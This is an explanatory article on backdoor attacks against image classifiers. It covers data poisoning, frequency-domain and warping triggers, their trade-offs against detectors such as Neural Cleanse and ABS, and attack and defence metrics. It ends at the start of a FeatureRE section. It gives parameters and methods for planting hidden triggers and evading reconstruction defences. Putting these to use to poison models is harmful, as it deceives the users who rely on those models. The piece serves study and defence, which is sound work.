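# Defending image models against backdoor triggers spread across the whole image or its frequency spectrum

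## Backdoors, triggers and the frequency content of images

An image classifier is a neural network that gives each image one label from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the network's labels match those on a large set of example images. A backdoor is a hidden rule in those weights that makes the classifier return a label chosen beforehand by an attacker, the target label, when an image contains a particular pattern or alteration, the trigger. The classifier works normally on other images.

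The best-known triggers are small patches, such as a sticker on a road sign, and researchers designed many defences to counter them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that most defences assume a fixed trigger pattern. But a trigger can also be a faint change to every pixel. Its frequency content, meaning how slowly or rapidly the change varies across the image, then matters a great deal.

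### Planting a backdoor by poisoning

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that most later work starts from. In its scenario, a user who lacks the computing power to train a network hires an outside company to do it. The user specifies the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) and accepts the trained weights only if the network reaches a target accuracy on a validation set, a batch of labelled images that the user kept private. The fixed architecture prevents a dishonest trainer from adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The trainer must instead find weights that make the user's network both classify ordinary images accurately and respond to the trigger.

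An attacker can produce such weights by poisoning the training data. The attacker copies a random fraction of the training images, pastes the trigger onto each copy and gives it the target label. The attacker then adds the copies to the training set and trains more or less as usual. The trigger perfectly predicts the label of these copies, while the rest of each image fits a different label, so training links the trigger to the target label.

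Their first test used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could activate the backdoor by accident. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of getting one digit labelled as another. The error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not get the attacker's label. Later papers often reduce BadNets to a plain white square. For example, *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) uses a block of 4 × 4 white pixels in the lower right corner of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes.

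An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because clean validation images practically never contain the trigger, and adding more of them would not help. Gu and colleagues found the same with road signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, but it labelled 90.3% of the triggered stop signs as speed limits. They then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

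They also found three groups of neurons in the road-sign network's last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present, which suggests that a defender could disable the backdoor by removing them. Retraining looked less promising. After they retrained the final layers on Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. This was a weak test of retraining, though, because the convolutional layers, which contain those neurons, stayed frozen.

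*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, separates attackers who can only tamper with the data from those who control the training and can shape the trigger and the model's weights together. An attacker who can alter images but not their labels is weaker still. Such "clean-label" attacks typically need more poisoned images, according to NIST, but they fit the realistic case where someone else labels the images.

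### What the defender has to work with

Wu and colleagues sort defences by when they act, which largely determines what the defender needs to have. Someone with the training set can search it for poisoned images before training, or use a training procedure that isolates suspicious images. Neither option is available to someone who downloads a finished model.

Defending a finished model requires its weights and, for most methods, a small set of clean images. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input change that makes the model give all images the same label, which can reveal the backdoor. Other methods try to remove the backdoor by pruning neurons or by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on clean images. The benchmark's fine-tuning runs used a clean set of 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. Users who downloaded the model because they had no data may not have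 that many. A few methods, such as the pruning method CLP, need only the weights.

The last opportunity to stop a backdoor attack is when an image arrives for classification. The defender can try to detect and reject triggered images, or alter the image so that the trigger stops working but the content survives (input purification). Some of these methods need only the model's predictions, so customers who send images to somebody else's model and get labels back can still use them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these defences add delay and cause false alarms.

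A defender has to make some assumption about the attack at each of these points. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without such an assumption, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. If every training image with a yellow square has the label "speed limit", a defender cannot tell from the data alone whether an attacker planted the pattern or it is a real feature of speed-limit signs. Khaddaj and colleagues made progress by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Many trigger-reconstruction methods assume instead that the trigger is in a fixed place.

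### Measuring attacks and defences

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Wu and colleagues tested rates from 0.1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that is 50 to 5,000 poisoned images.

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model labels correctly, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. For the white corner square on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 86.01%, against 87.12% without an attack, and an ASR of 94.80%. Papers differ on which images count towards the ASR. The formula of Abbasi and colleagues includes every test image, even those that already belong to the target class, so a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on ten equally common classes. Wang and colleagues count only images that receive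 a wrong label, so the same classifier would have an ASR of 0%. An ASR of 10% after a defence can therefore mean that the backdoor is gone under the first definition, but that it survives under the second.

A low ASR also leaves open whether the defence restored the right label, since the image may simply land in a third class. For this reason Wu and colleagues add robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their original label back. They found that the shortfall grew with the number of classes. They also combine the two main measures into a defence effectiveness rate:

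$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{clean}})+1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy that the defence causes. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, so a DER of 0.6 is poor. Most defences in the benchmark scored high against BadNets and low against Blended, an equally old attack that mixes a faint second picture into the whole image.

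Methods that flag suspicious images need other measures. The true positive rate is the share of triggered images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Some papers instead give the false acceptance rate, which is one minus the true positive rate, and the false rejection rate, which is the same as the false positive rate. A stricter threshold improves one rate at the expense of the other, so neither means much alone. Even a low false positive rate matters because triggers are rare. If one incoming image in a thousand carries a trigger, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% raises about fifty false alarms for each triggered image.

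Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses how far the trigger alters the image. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the clean and the triggered image. The unit is the decibel, and a higher value means a fainter change. The white corner square came out at 23.8 decibels, which corresponds to an MSE of about 271. One gets that figure by changing a sixty-fourth of the pixels, the share that a 4 × 4 block covers, by about 130 levels each. Changing every pixel by about 16 levels gives the same figure. PSNR is a measure of total change, and it contains no information about where the change lies.

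### Images as sums of waves

The same image that one describes pixel by pixel can also be written as a weighted sum of wave patterns, some varying slowly across the picture and others rapidly. The weights are the frequency coefficients. A standard way to compute them is the two-dimensional discrete cosine transform (DCT), which the JPEG image format also uses. For an $N\times N$ image with pixel values $x(n_1,n_2)$ it is

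$$X(k_1,k_2)=c(k_1)\,c(k_2)\sum_{n_1=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n_2=0}^{N-1}x(n_1,n_2)\cos\frac{\pi(2n_1+1)k_1}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n_2+1)k_2}{2N}$$

with $c(0)=\sqrt{1/N}$ and $c(k)=\sqrt{2/N}$ for every other $k$. The indices $k_1$ and $k_2$ run from 0 to $N-1$ and give the frequency in the vertical and horizontal directions. A colour image has three channels, each with its own transform.

An image of four pixels is enough to show what happens:

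$$\begin{pmatrix}100&104\\102&106\end{pmatrix}\longrightarrow\begin{pmatrix}206&-4\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The 206 is half the sum of the pixels, so it represents overall brightness. The −4 comes from the rise in brightness from left to right and the −2 from the smaller rise from top to bottom. The 0 means the block contains no checkerboard pattern.

Now brighten the bottom-right pixel by 40, a miniature of the single-pixel trigger. The transform is linear, so, as Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, point out, adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's coefficients to the image's coefficients. For this trigger they are 20, −20, −20 and 20. A change to one pixel has spread evenly over all four frequencies. The reverse also holds: add 20 to the checkerboard coefficient alone, and all four pixels move by 10, which is how a change to a single coefficient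 can produce a whole-image trigger. (A patch that replaces pixels fits the same account if one takes the trigger to be the difference between the altered and the original image, though that difference then varies from image to image.)

A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 frequency coefficients per channel. In the usual layout, the coefficient for overall brightness is at the top left, with the low frequencies around it. The high frequencies are at the bottom right, and the middle frequencies lie along the diagonal joining the other two corners.

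The energy of an image is the sum of its squared pixel values. With the factors $c(k)$ above, the DCT is orthonormal, which means that it acts on the list of pixel values like a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and leaves its length unchanged. Hence

$$\sum_{n_1,n_2}x(n_1,n_2)^2=\sum_{k_1,k_2}X(k_1,k_2)^2$$

This is Parseval's theorem. In the four-pixel example, both sides equal 42,456. The theorem also applies to the trigger, so one can compute the mean squared error, and therefore the PSNR, from either the coefficients or the pixels. An attacker limited to a fixed total change can move energy between frequencies but gains no extra energy by doing so.

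The discrete Fourier transform does a similar job with complex numbers:

$$F(k_1,k_2)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n_1,n_2}x(n_1,n_2)\,e^{-2\pi i(k_1n_1+k_2n_2)/N}=A(k_1,k_2)\,e^{i\varphi(k_1,k_2)}$$

The amplitude $A$ is the strength of a wave, and the phase $\varphi$ sets where its crests fall. For example, a row of four pixels with values 1, 0, 0, 0 and a row with values 0, 1, 0, 0 both have amplitude ½ at all four frequencies, using the one-dimensional scaling factor $1/\sqrt{N}$. Only the phases differ, because the bright dot has moved one step. An attacker can change the amplitudes and leave the phases unchanged, which preserves much of the picture's layout.

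Parseval's theorem holds for this transform too, with $A^2$ in place of $X^2$. Many software libraries omit the factor $1/N$ by default, which makes the energies $N^2$ times too large. Wang and colleagues preferred the DCT for their attack because it concentrates an image's energy in fewer coefficients. The Fourier transform treats the image as one tile in a repeating pattern, so a bright left edge and a dark right edge create a sharp jump where the tiles meet. The DCT in effect mirrors the image at its borders, which removes the jump.

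### Why natural images are mostly low-frequency

Low frequencies contribute much more to photographs than high ones. Zeng and colleagues averaged the DCT spectra of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and of 1,000 photographs from PubFig, a collection of faces, and found that the contribution fell steadily from low frequencies to high ones. Their result agrees with classic studies in which the average spectrum of natural images falls roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the frequency and $\alpha$ is about 2. If we read the spectrum as energy per coefficient, a coefficient at twice the frequency has about a quarter of the energy.

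Zeng and colleagues explain this by noting that most colour changes in a picture are gradual, as in a sky, a wall or a cheek. Neighbouring pixels are therefore nearly equal, and the rapid waves get little weight. In the four-pixel block above, overall brightness alone accounts for 99.95% of the energy. Edges contain high frequencies, but they take up little of the picture. Even for a perfectly sharp edge, the amplitudes of the waves fall as $1/f$ and their energy as $1/f^2$.

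Energy is less concentrated at low frequencies than it appears from the formula, because there are many more high-frequency coefficients than low-frequency ones. Under an exact $1/f^2$ law, if each frequency band is twice as wide as the one before, it has four times as many coefficients with a quarter of the energy per coefficient, so every band holds about the same total. For frequencies from 1 to 16, those below 4 would hold half the energy in roughly a sixteenth of the coefficients.

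A trigger is harder to detect in an image's spectrum at low frequencies, where the coefficients are already large and vary widely between photographs. A change of the same energy stands out more at high frequencies, where a clean image has almost none. High frequencies are better for hiding a trigger from people, however. Wang and colleagues note that people barely notice small changes at middle and high frequencies, and that a low-frequency change becomes visible if the attacker makes it too strong.

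## Spread across the pixels and spread across the spectrum

Papers on faint triggers call them "invisible", "global" or "dispersed", but these words don't distinguish how many pixels a trigger changes from how many frequency coefficients it changes. Cutting out a small suspicious region works only if the trigger changes few pixels, while filtering out a band of frequencies works only if the trigger depends on that band. A trigger can therefore survive one of these defences and be easily removed by the other.

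### One patch and one wave

Raising a 4 × 4 block in the top-left corner of a single 32 × 32 channel by 200 grey levels produces a change with an energy of 16 × 200² = 640,000. That averages 625 for each of the 1,024 coefficients of an orthonormal DCT, so the root-mean-square change per coefficient is 25.

The changes to individual coefficients differ widely from this average. Coefficient (1, 1) changes by about 190 and coefficient (31, 31) by less than 1, while 183 coefficients do not change at all because their cosines cancel over the four pixels. The 64 lowest frequencies receive about 82% of the energy, so a plain patch is mostly low-frequency in absolute terms. But the other 18% amounts to about 11 units per coefficient, and much of it is at frequencies where photographs have very little energy.

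Now leave the pixels alone and raise one coefficient, (15, 15), by 30. The pixel at position $(n_1,n_2)$ changes by

$$30\cdot\frac{2}{32}\cos\frac{15\pi(2n_1+1)}{64}\cos\frac{15\pi(2n_2+1)}{64}$$

which is never more than 1.875 grey levels. Neither cosine is ever exactly zero, so every pixel moves, although saving the image in whole grey levels cancels the change at about two fifths of them.

The patch is also stronger, with about 700 times as much energy as the wave, but its strength doesn't affect how spread out it is. A patch with the wave's energy would raise each of its 16 pixels by 7.5 levels and still cover only those 16 pixels.

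A trigger can also spread across both the pixels and the spectrum. An attacker can create such a broadband whole-image trigger by adding the same random pattern of plus and minus ones to every image. All 1,024 pixels move by one level, and the coefficients move by 1 in root mean square, so no pixel or frequency stands out. However, no trigger can be narrow in both senses. For the Fourier transform, the number of changed pixels multiplied by the number of changed coefficients is always at least the number of pixels in the channel. A 16-pixel patch must therefore alter at least 64 of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients, however the attacker shades it. Patches always spread across the spectrum to some extent, while a whole-image trigger can be narrow or broad in frequency.

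### Triggers made of a few waves

SIG, an early whole-image attack by Barni and colleagues, adds a sine wave of brightness to the image. Wang and colleagues measured it at 25.2 decibels on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a wave that rises and falls by about 20 grey levels. They note that people can see the stripes.

Their own attack, FTrojan, uses much weaker waves. It converts the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (U and V), because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour. It then raises coefficients (15, 15) and (31, 31) in both colour channels by 30 and converts the image back. It uses both a middle and a high frequency so that a filter that removes one may leave the other. For larger photographs, the attack works on separate 32 × 32 blocks and raises the coefficients by 50. Because it always adds the same amount to the same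 coefficients, FTrojan in effect adds the same faint pattern of pixels to every image.

With a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, FTrojan reached an ASR of 99.97% at a PSNR of 40.9 decibels, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The paper gives 98.78% as the standard version's average ASR, but that figure averages every variant and dataset in its results table. The standard version alone averages 99.67% over five datasets. A variant that alters red, green and blue directly had a better PSNR on CIFAR-10, 45.7 decibels, but a lower ASR, 95.99%. Using the chrominance channels, as the standard version does, evidently made the trigger easier to learn but did not reduce the total change to the image. Any gain in invisibility would have to come from how human vision works, which PSNR does not model.

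The paper's printed transform formula scales non-zero frequencies by $2/\sqrt{N}$, whereas an orthonormal transform scales them by $\sqrt{2/N}$, as in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (Yue, Liang and colleagues, 2022). Under the printed formula, a shift of 30 would be only half as strong. The reported PSNR, however, matches the orthonormal transform. Shifting two orthonormal coefficients by 30 in each of the three channels gives a mean squared error of 2 × 900 / 1,024 ≈ 1.76, or 45.7 decibels, which is exactly the figure reported for the red, green and blue variant. The printed formula, with its exact inverse, would give 51.7 decibels. The experiments therefore almost certainly used the orthonormal transform, so the worked example above applies to them.

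### Why low-frequency placements did worse

Wang and colleagues also varied the trigger's position in the spectrum while keeping its magnitude at 30. They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes.

| Coefficient shifted | ASR on CIFAR-10 (%) | ASR on GTSRB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 84.16 | 81.49 |
| (4, 4) | 70.85 | 44.71 |
| (8, 8) | 13.72 | 77.11 |
| (8, 20) | 96.91 | 94.63 |
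| (12, 12) | 90.36 | 96.65 |
| (12, 16) | 99.36 | 91.75 |
| (20, 20) | 99.71 | 95.21 |
| (24, 24) | 99.58 | 94.27 |
| (28, 28) | 99.94 | 98.73 |

They give no reason for the drop at low frequencies. A plausible one is masking: the natural variation that makes a low-frequency trigger hard to detect may also make it hard for the network to learn. Let $\delta_k$ be the shift in coefficient $k$ and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of that coefficient over clean images. If the coefficients vary independently and follow bell curves, the best possible detector of a known trigger separates triggered from clean images by

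$$d=\sqrt{\sum_k\frac{\delta_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}}$$

standard deviations. For a single coefficient this is just $\delta/\sigma$. If the energy of natural images falls as $1/f^2$, then $\sigma$ falls as $1/f$, so a shift of 30 at (28, 28) stands out seven times as clearly as the same shift at (4, 4). To compensate, the attacker would have to raise coefficient (4, 4) by 210, which moves some pixels by 13 levels.

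Masking would also explain the loss of clean accuracy. When many clean images appear to contain the trigger, a network cannot link the trigger to the target label without mislabelling some of those images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was between 82.8% and 84.6% for the three lowest placements and between 85.5% and 87.0% for the others. But masking cannot explain all the results, because it would make (8, 8) work better than (4, 4), and on CIFAR-10 (8, 8) worked far worse. The paper reports one figure per placement, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of this.

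Suppose a broadband trigger shifts each of 1,024 coefficients by a tenth of its natural standard deviation. The shift is too small to notice in any single coefficient, but for all of them together the formula gives $d=\sqrt{1024}/10=3.2$, a clear separation. Combining the coefficients this way requires knowing the trigger's pattern. A network trained on poisoned images has had thousands of chances to learn it, while a defender may have had none. The calculation shows what is possible, but real networks are not ideal detectors, and any given network may not achieve this separation.

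### Replacing coefficients instead of adding to them

FTrojan's pixel pattern is fixed, so a defender who recovers it once can recognise it everywhere. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, avoid this weakness by overwriting frequency coefficients with preset values. Each coefficient changes by the preset value minus its original value, so the pixel pattern differs from image to image even though the rule is the same.

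Their attack, CYO for short, also chooses its frequencies more carefully. The attacker, who could be a dishonest company hired to do the training, first trains a clean network on the victim's data and architecture. The attacker then adds each Fourier wave in turn to a batch of images, records how many errors the network makes, and overwrites the frequencies that caused the most. On ImageNet photographs with a 2% poisoning rate, this gave an ASR of 98.01%, against 60.49% and 66.11% for two random choices of frequencies at a similar PSNR. Hammoud and Ghanem explain that the network already relies on the sensitive frequencies, so it learns a trigger there easily. The chosen frequencies need not be neighbours, but CYO is narrow-band in the sense relevant here because its energy lies in a small share of the coefficients.

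Yue and colleagues also overwrite coefficients. They select frequencies that common filters barely affect and whose values vary most between images, so that the pixel pattern varies as much as possible. They add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so all labels stay correct. They report ASRs above 90%. The trade-off for this robustness is a large change to the image. The trigger averages 24.1 decibels on CIFAR-10, about the same total change as a white square in the corner, but spread more thinly.

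### Triggers confined to low frequencies

Zeng and colleagues wanted a trigger with no trace at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, they tried five triggers made by the obvious method, blurring a random patch or picture. These averaged an attack success rate (ASR) of only 75.54%, with clean accuracy down to 76.29%.

Their better method starts from a network trained on clean data and a blank trigger $r$. For each image that the network does not yet assign to the target label, they compute the small change $\delta$ that would push it most strongly in that direction, and update the trigger by

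$$r\leftarrow(r+\delta*g)*g$$

where $g$ is a blurring filter and $*$ denotes convolution, the sliding weighted average that applies it. Convolution in pixels is multiplication in the Fourier spectrum, so each pass suppresses the high frequencies again. They had first tried to search freely and reject any trigger that was too rough, but the search kept producing isolated spikes. As the target label they choose the class into which the trigger already pushes the most images. They also rescale the triggered image to the valid range instead of clipping it, which preserves the relative sizes of the pixel values.

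The resulting trigger reached an ASR of 97.25% at a poisoning rate of 10%, with clean accuracy of 84.54%, compared with 85.50% for the clean network. The ASR was around 95% after a single pass through the training data, when the network still labelled fewer than 30% of its training images correctly. An attacker who optimises the pattern can therefore plant a backdoor with a low-frequency trigger. However, because the search looks for patterns that fool a clean network, even a network with no backdoor would mislabel some images with this trigger.

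FIBA, which Feng and colleagues developed for medical images, uses a Fourier transform to mix some of a second picture's low-frequency amplitudes into the image while keeping the image's own phases. The change in pixels depends on both pictures, so it varies from image to image. Its strength also depends heavily on the settings. Hammoud and Ghanem measured FIBA at 19.4 decibels on CIFAR-10, whereas Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured 29.5 in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, a tenfold difference in the trigger's energy.

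### Blending and warping

For an image $x$, a second picture $t$ and a small weight $w$, the Blend attack produces

$$x'=(1-w)\,x+w\,t$$

Blend adds $w(t-x)$ to the image. This is a scaled difference between two pictures, so its spectrum is usually strongest at low frequencies but has energy in every band. Zeng and colleagues, who used a cartoon cat as the second picture, found more high-frequency energy in the blended images than in clean ones. They attribute it to the larger jumps between neighbouring pixels when two unrelated pictures overlap. Blend is effective but conspicuous. Gao and colleagues report an ASR of 99.97% for it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, at only 19.0 decibels.

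WaNet adds nothing to the image. It moves each pixel's content by a small displacement $\mathbf d$ that varies smoothly across the picture, as if someone had printed the photograph on rubber and stretched it slightly. For small displacements,

$$x'(\mathbf n)\approx x(\mathbf n)+\mathbf d(\mathbf n)\cdot\nabla x(\mathbf n)$$

where $\nabla x$ is the local slope in brightness. A flat wall hardly changes, and an edge changes a good deal. The displacement field is the same for every image, but the pixel differences are not, so there is no pattern that a defender could subtract.

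The formula also suggests that the difference WaNet makes to an image has energy in all frequency bands. Taking the slope multiplies the amplitude of each wave by its frequency, and amplitudes in natural images fall roughly as $1/f$, so the two effects nearly cancel. Much of the difference is a change of phase, because a gentle warp is close to a plain shift in each part of the picture.

Hammoud and Ghanem compared five of these attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, VGG19, though they took the SIG figures from an earlier paper:

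| Attack | Where the change lies in the spectrum | Same pixel change in every image? | ASR at 3% poisoning | ASR at 10% poisoning | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | One wave | Yes | 99.23 | 99.40 | 25.1 |
| FTrojan | One middle and one high frequency | Yes | 99.99 | 100.00 | 41.0 |
| CYO | A few frequencies to which the network is sensitive | No | 99.43 | 99.97 | 43.2 |
| FIBA | Low frequencies | No | 90.10 | 95.86 | 19.4 |
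| WaNet | All bands, mostly at edges | No | 32.86 | 96.96 | 31.5 |

WaNet needed far more poisoned images than the others, which suggests that a rule about displacement is harder for a network to learn than a wave of known frequency. The two faintest triggers in the table also have the most concentrated spectra apart from SIG, so the attacker could keep the total change small without spreading it over many frequencies. These experiments do not include a trigger that is both as faint as FTrojan and evenly spread over all bands.

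### Hiding in several representations at once

Gao and colleagues argue that most earlier triggers are visible either in the image or in its spectrum. Their attack, DUBA, works in stages and is meant to hide the trigger in both.

DUBA first applies a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse copy and the fine detail lost in making that copy, and then splits the coarse copy again. It mixes the fine detail of a trigger picture (a dog's ear in most of the experiments) into the second and third levels of detail of the clean image and leaves the finest level unchanged. On a 32 × 32 image, the trigger therefore enters at roughly indices 4 to 16, the lower middle of the spectrum, although the paper describes it as high-frequency information.

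The next stage replaces the Fourier amplitudes of the altered image with those of the clean one, so that only the phases still carry the trigger. This left faint lines in the picture, and Gao and colleagues added a stage to smooth them. They apply the DCT twice to both the altered image $p$ and the clean image $x$, and mix the two with weight $\lambda$ at each step on the way back. They argue that two transforms fuse the images more deeply than one, which would be no different from mixing pixels. But two linear transforms in succession are still linear, and the algebra gives

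$$\lambda\big(\lambda p+(1-\lambda)x\big)+(1-\lambda)x=\lambda^2p+(1-\lambda^2)x$$

With their setting of $\lambda=0.7$, this is an ordinary blend of 49% altered image and 51% clean image, which hides the trigger by roughly halving it. Blending also partly undoes the previous stage, because averaging two waves of equal amplitude but different phase produces a weaker wave, so the amplitudes no longer exactly match those of the clean image.

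DUBA's ASR rose from 20% at a blend weight $\lambda$ of 1% to 70.11% at 9%, 95.42% at 25% and 99.98% at 49%. In its last stage, DUBA removes the trigger where the clean image is almost black or almost white, because it would be visible there. The attacker poisons the training images with a weaker version of the trigger than the one used later to activate the backdoor.

DUBA scored 38.0 decibels on CIFAR-10, better than BadNets, Blend, WaNet and FIBA in the same experiments. The comparison did not include FTrojan, which has a higher published figure. The claim that DUBA's trigger is invisible in the spectrum also needs qualifying, because at 38.0 decibels the pixels differ from the clean image by about 3.2 levels in root mean square, and by Parseval's theorem the DCT coefficients differ by the same amount. A trigger can leave the Fourier amplitudes almost unchanged, but it must still appear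 in any transform that keeps all the information in the image. DUBA can make its changes resemble natural variation, so that a detector without the clean original has nothing to compare them with.

*3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) hides the trigger in the features that the network computes internally, as well as in the pixels and the spectrum. Several defences rely on triggered and clean images activating different neurons, even when both receive the same label. To reduce that difference, the attacker trains a preliminary network and uses Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that most influence a prediction, to extract features from clean images. The attacker then embeds these features as the trigger through the DCT and limits how much any pixel can change.

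According to Yin and colleagues, earlier attacks that disguised their internal features generally required control over training, while theirs requires only the ability to poison data. If the disguise works, a planted pattern is even harder to tell from a real feature of the data, because the trigger consists of features that are useful for the network's task.

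## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

In trigger reconstruction, the defender searches for a change that forces one label on every image, and treats an unusually easy one as a sign of a backdoor. The search will find such a change in any model, because a large enough change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a ship. The defender therefore needs an assumption about how a planted trigger differs from these ordinary changes.

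### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the method that most later ones build on. (Despite the surnames, they are not the team behind FTrojan.) They describe a triggered image as

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is a picture called the pattern, $m$ is a mask that gives each pixel of the pattern an opacity between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and has no effect where the mask is 0. All three colour channels share one mask.

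The defender picks a label $y_t$ and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

over the clean images. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model $f$ gives the label $y_t$, and $\|m\|_1$, the sum of all mask values, penalises large masks. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the images still receive the label. The result is roughly the smallest mask that forces this label on nearly everything. The defender then repeats the search for every other label. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds and the whole job took 5.2 hours.

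The last step looks for a label whose mask is suspiciously small. If $s_i$ is the mask size for label $i$, the anomaly index is

$$I_i=\frac{|s_i-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of $|s_j-\text{median}(s)|$ over all labels. For values that follow a bell curve, the factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation. A label with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median counts as a target label.

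Suppose ten labels need masks of 15, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 87.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the label with the mask of 15 has an index of 3.9 and the model fails the test. If that label needed a mask of 60 instead, its index would be 1.5 and the model would pass.

In the original experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were below 2. For a white 4 × 4 square on traffic signs, the search found a mask in the right place with a size of 14.71, close to the true size of 16. In a face-recognition model with a much larger square, it found a trigger less than a tenth of the size, in a different part of the picture, that worked about as well. The search can therefore detect a backdoor without recovering the attacker's own trigger, because it only needs to find some compact change that activates the backdoor.

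### When the mask is not small

The argument behind the index has four premises:

1. The trigger works on almost any image, so the change needed to force the target label on everything is no larger than the trigger.
2. Measured by its mask, the trigger is much smaller than the change needed to force any other label on everything.
3. The search comes close to the smallest mask that works.
4. Most labels have no backdoor, so the median describes clean labels.

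A whole-image trigger can violate the assumption that the true trigger needs an unusually small mask. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on GTSRB's traffic signs and found that beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the target label's mask no longer stood out. This limit depends on how large the clean labels' masks are. It was 18% of the image on MNIST, which has ten labels, and 39% on the model with 1,283 labels. The researchers thought people would usually notice such large triggers, but acknowledged that someone might find a way to make them less obvious.

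Blend mixes a faint second picture into the image. With a weight of 0.2, it needs a mask with an opacity of 0.2 at each of the 1,024 pixels. These opacities add up to a mask size of about 205, slightly more than the 196 of a fully opaque 14 × 14 square.

Neural Cleanse also failed to detect FTrojan, which adds the same faint waves to every image. Wang and colleagues, who designed FTrojan, measured an anomaly index of 1.62 on GTSRB and 1.85 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.33 and 1.25 for clean models. They explain that Neural Cleanse works on small, fixed triggers, while theirs covers the whole image. Zeng and colleagues likewise say reconstruction fails on their smooth triggers because it assumes a local patch.

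For FTrojan this explanation is incomplete, because the penalty measures the mask's total opacity, not the number of pixels it covers. At a mid-grey pixel, a mask value of $m$ with a black or white pattern shifts the brightness by about $128m$ levels. FTrojan's PSNR of 40.9 decibels corresponds to a typical shift of 2.3 levels, which needs an opacity of about 0.018, or a total of 18 over the whole image. The total is somewhat higher in practice because the three colour channels share one mask. A mask that imitates FTrojan fairly well would therefore cover every pixel and still be almost as small, by Neural Cleanse's measure, as the mask of a 4 × 4 patch. Either the search missed this solution or the clean labels had masks nearly as small, and the published indices don't show which.

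*Pick your Poison* (2023) also reports that the search sometimes gets stuck in a poor solution, even on the patch triggers it was designed for. The search can also find a near-perfect trigger for a label that has no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one such trigger for the "airplane" label looked like an aeroplane, so even a clean model would have good reason to assign that label.

A threshold of 1.5 would have flagged both FTrojan models and passed both clean ones, but four models are too few to justify it. It would also have missed one of the backdoors in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), whose index on CIFAR-10 was 0.81, below the clean model's 1.32. Researchers still use mask size as a baseline test. For example, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents an attack on pretrained vision models, ranks classes by it.

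### ABS and the number of neurons involved

ABS, another early method, stimulates each neuron individually and checks whether the probability of some label rises sharply whatever the input. It then uses the neurons that have this effect to reconstruct a trigger, which it adds to clean images. If the model assigns that label to most of these images, ABS reports a backdoor.

On the CIFAR-10 model with FTrojan's backdoor, the trigger that ABS reconstructed had an ASR of 0%, the same as on a clean model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a trigger scattered over the image may affect many neurons, whereas ABS looks for one or a few.

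However, a trigger that covers many pixels can still act through only a few neurons. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, so a single filter tuned to the trigger's wave could respond to it across the whole image. ABS has found some whole-image triggers, as the comparison below shows.

### FeatureRE: searching among the network's features

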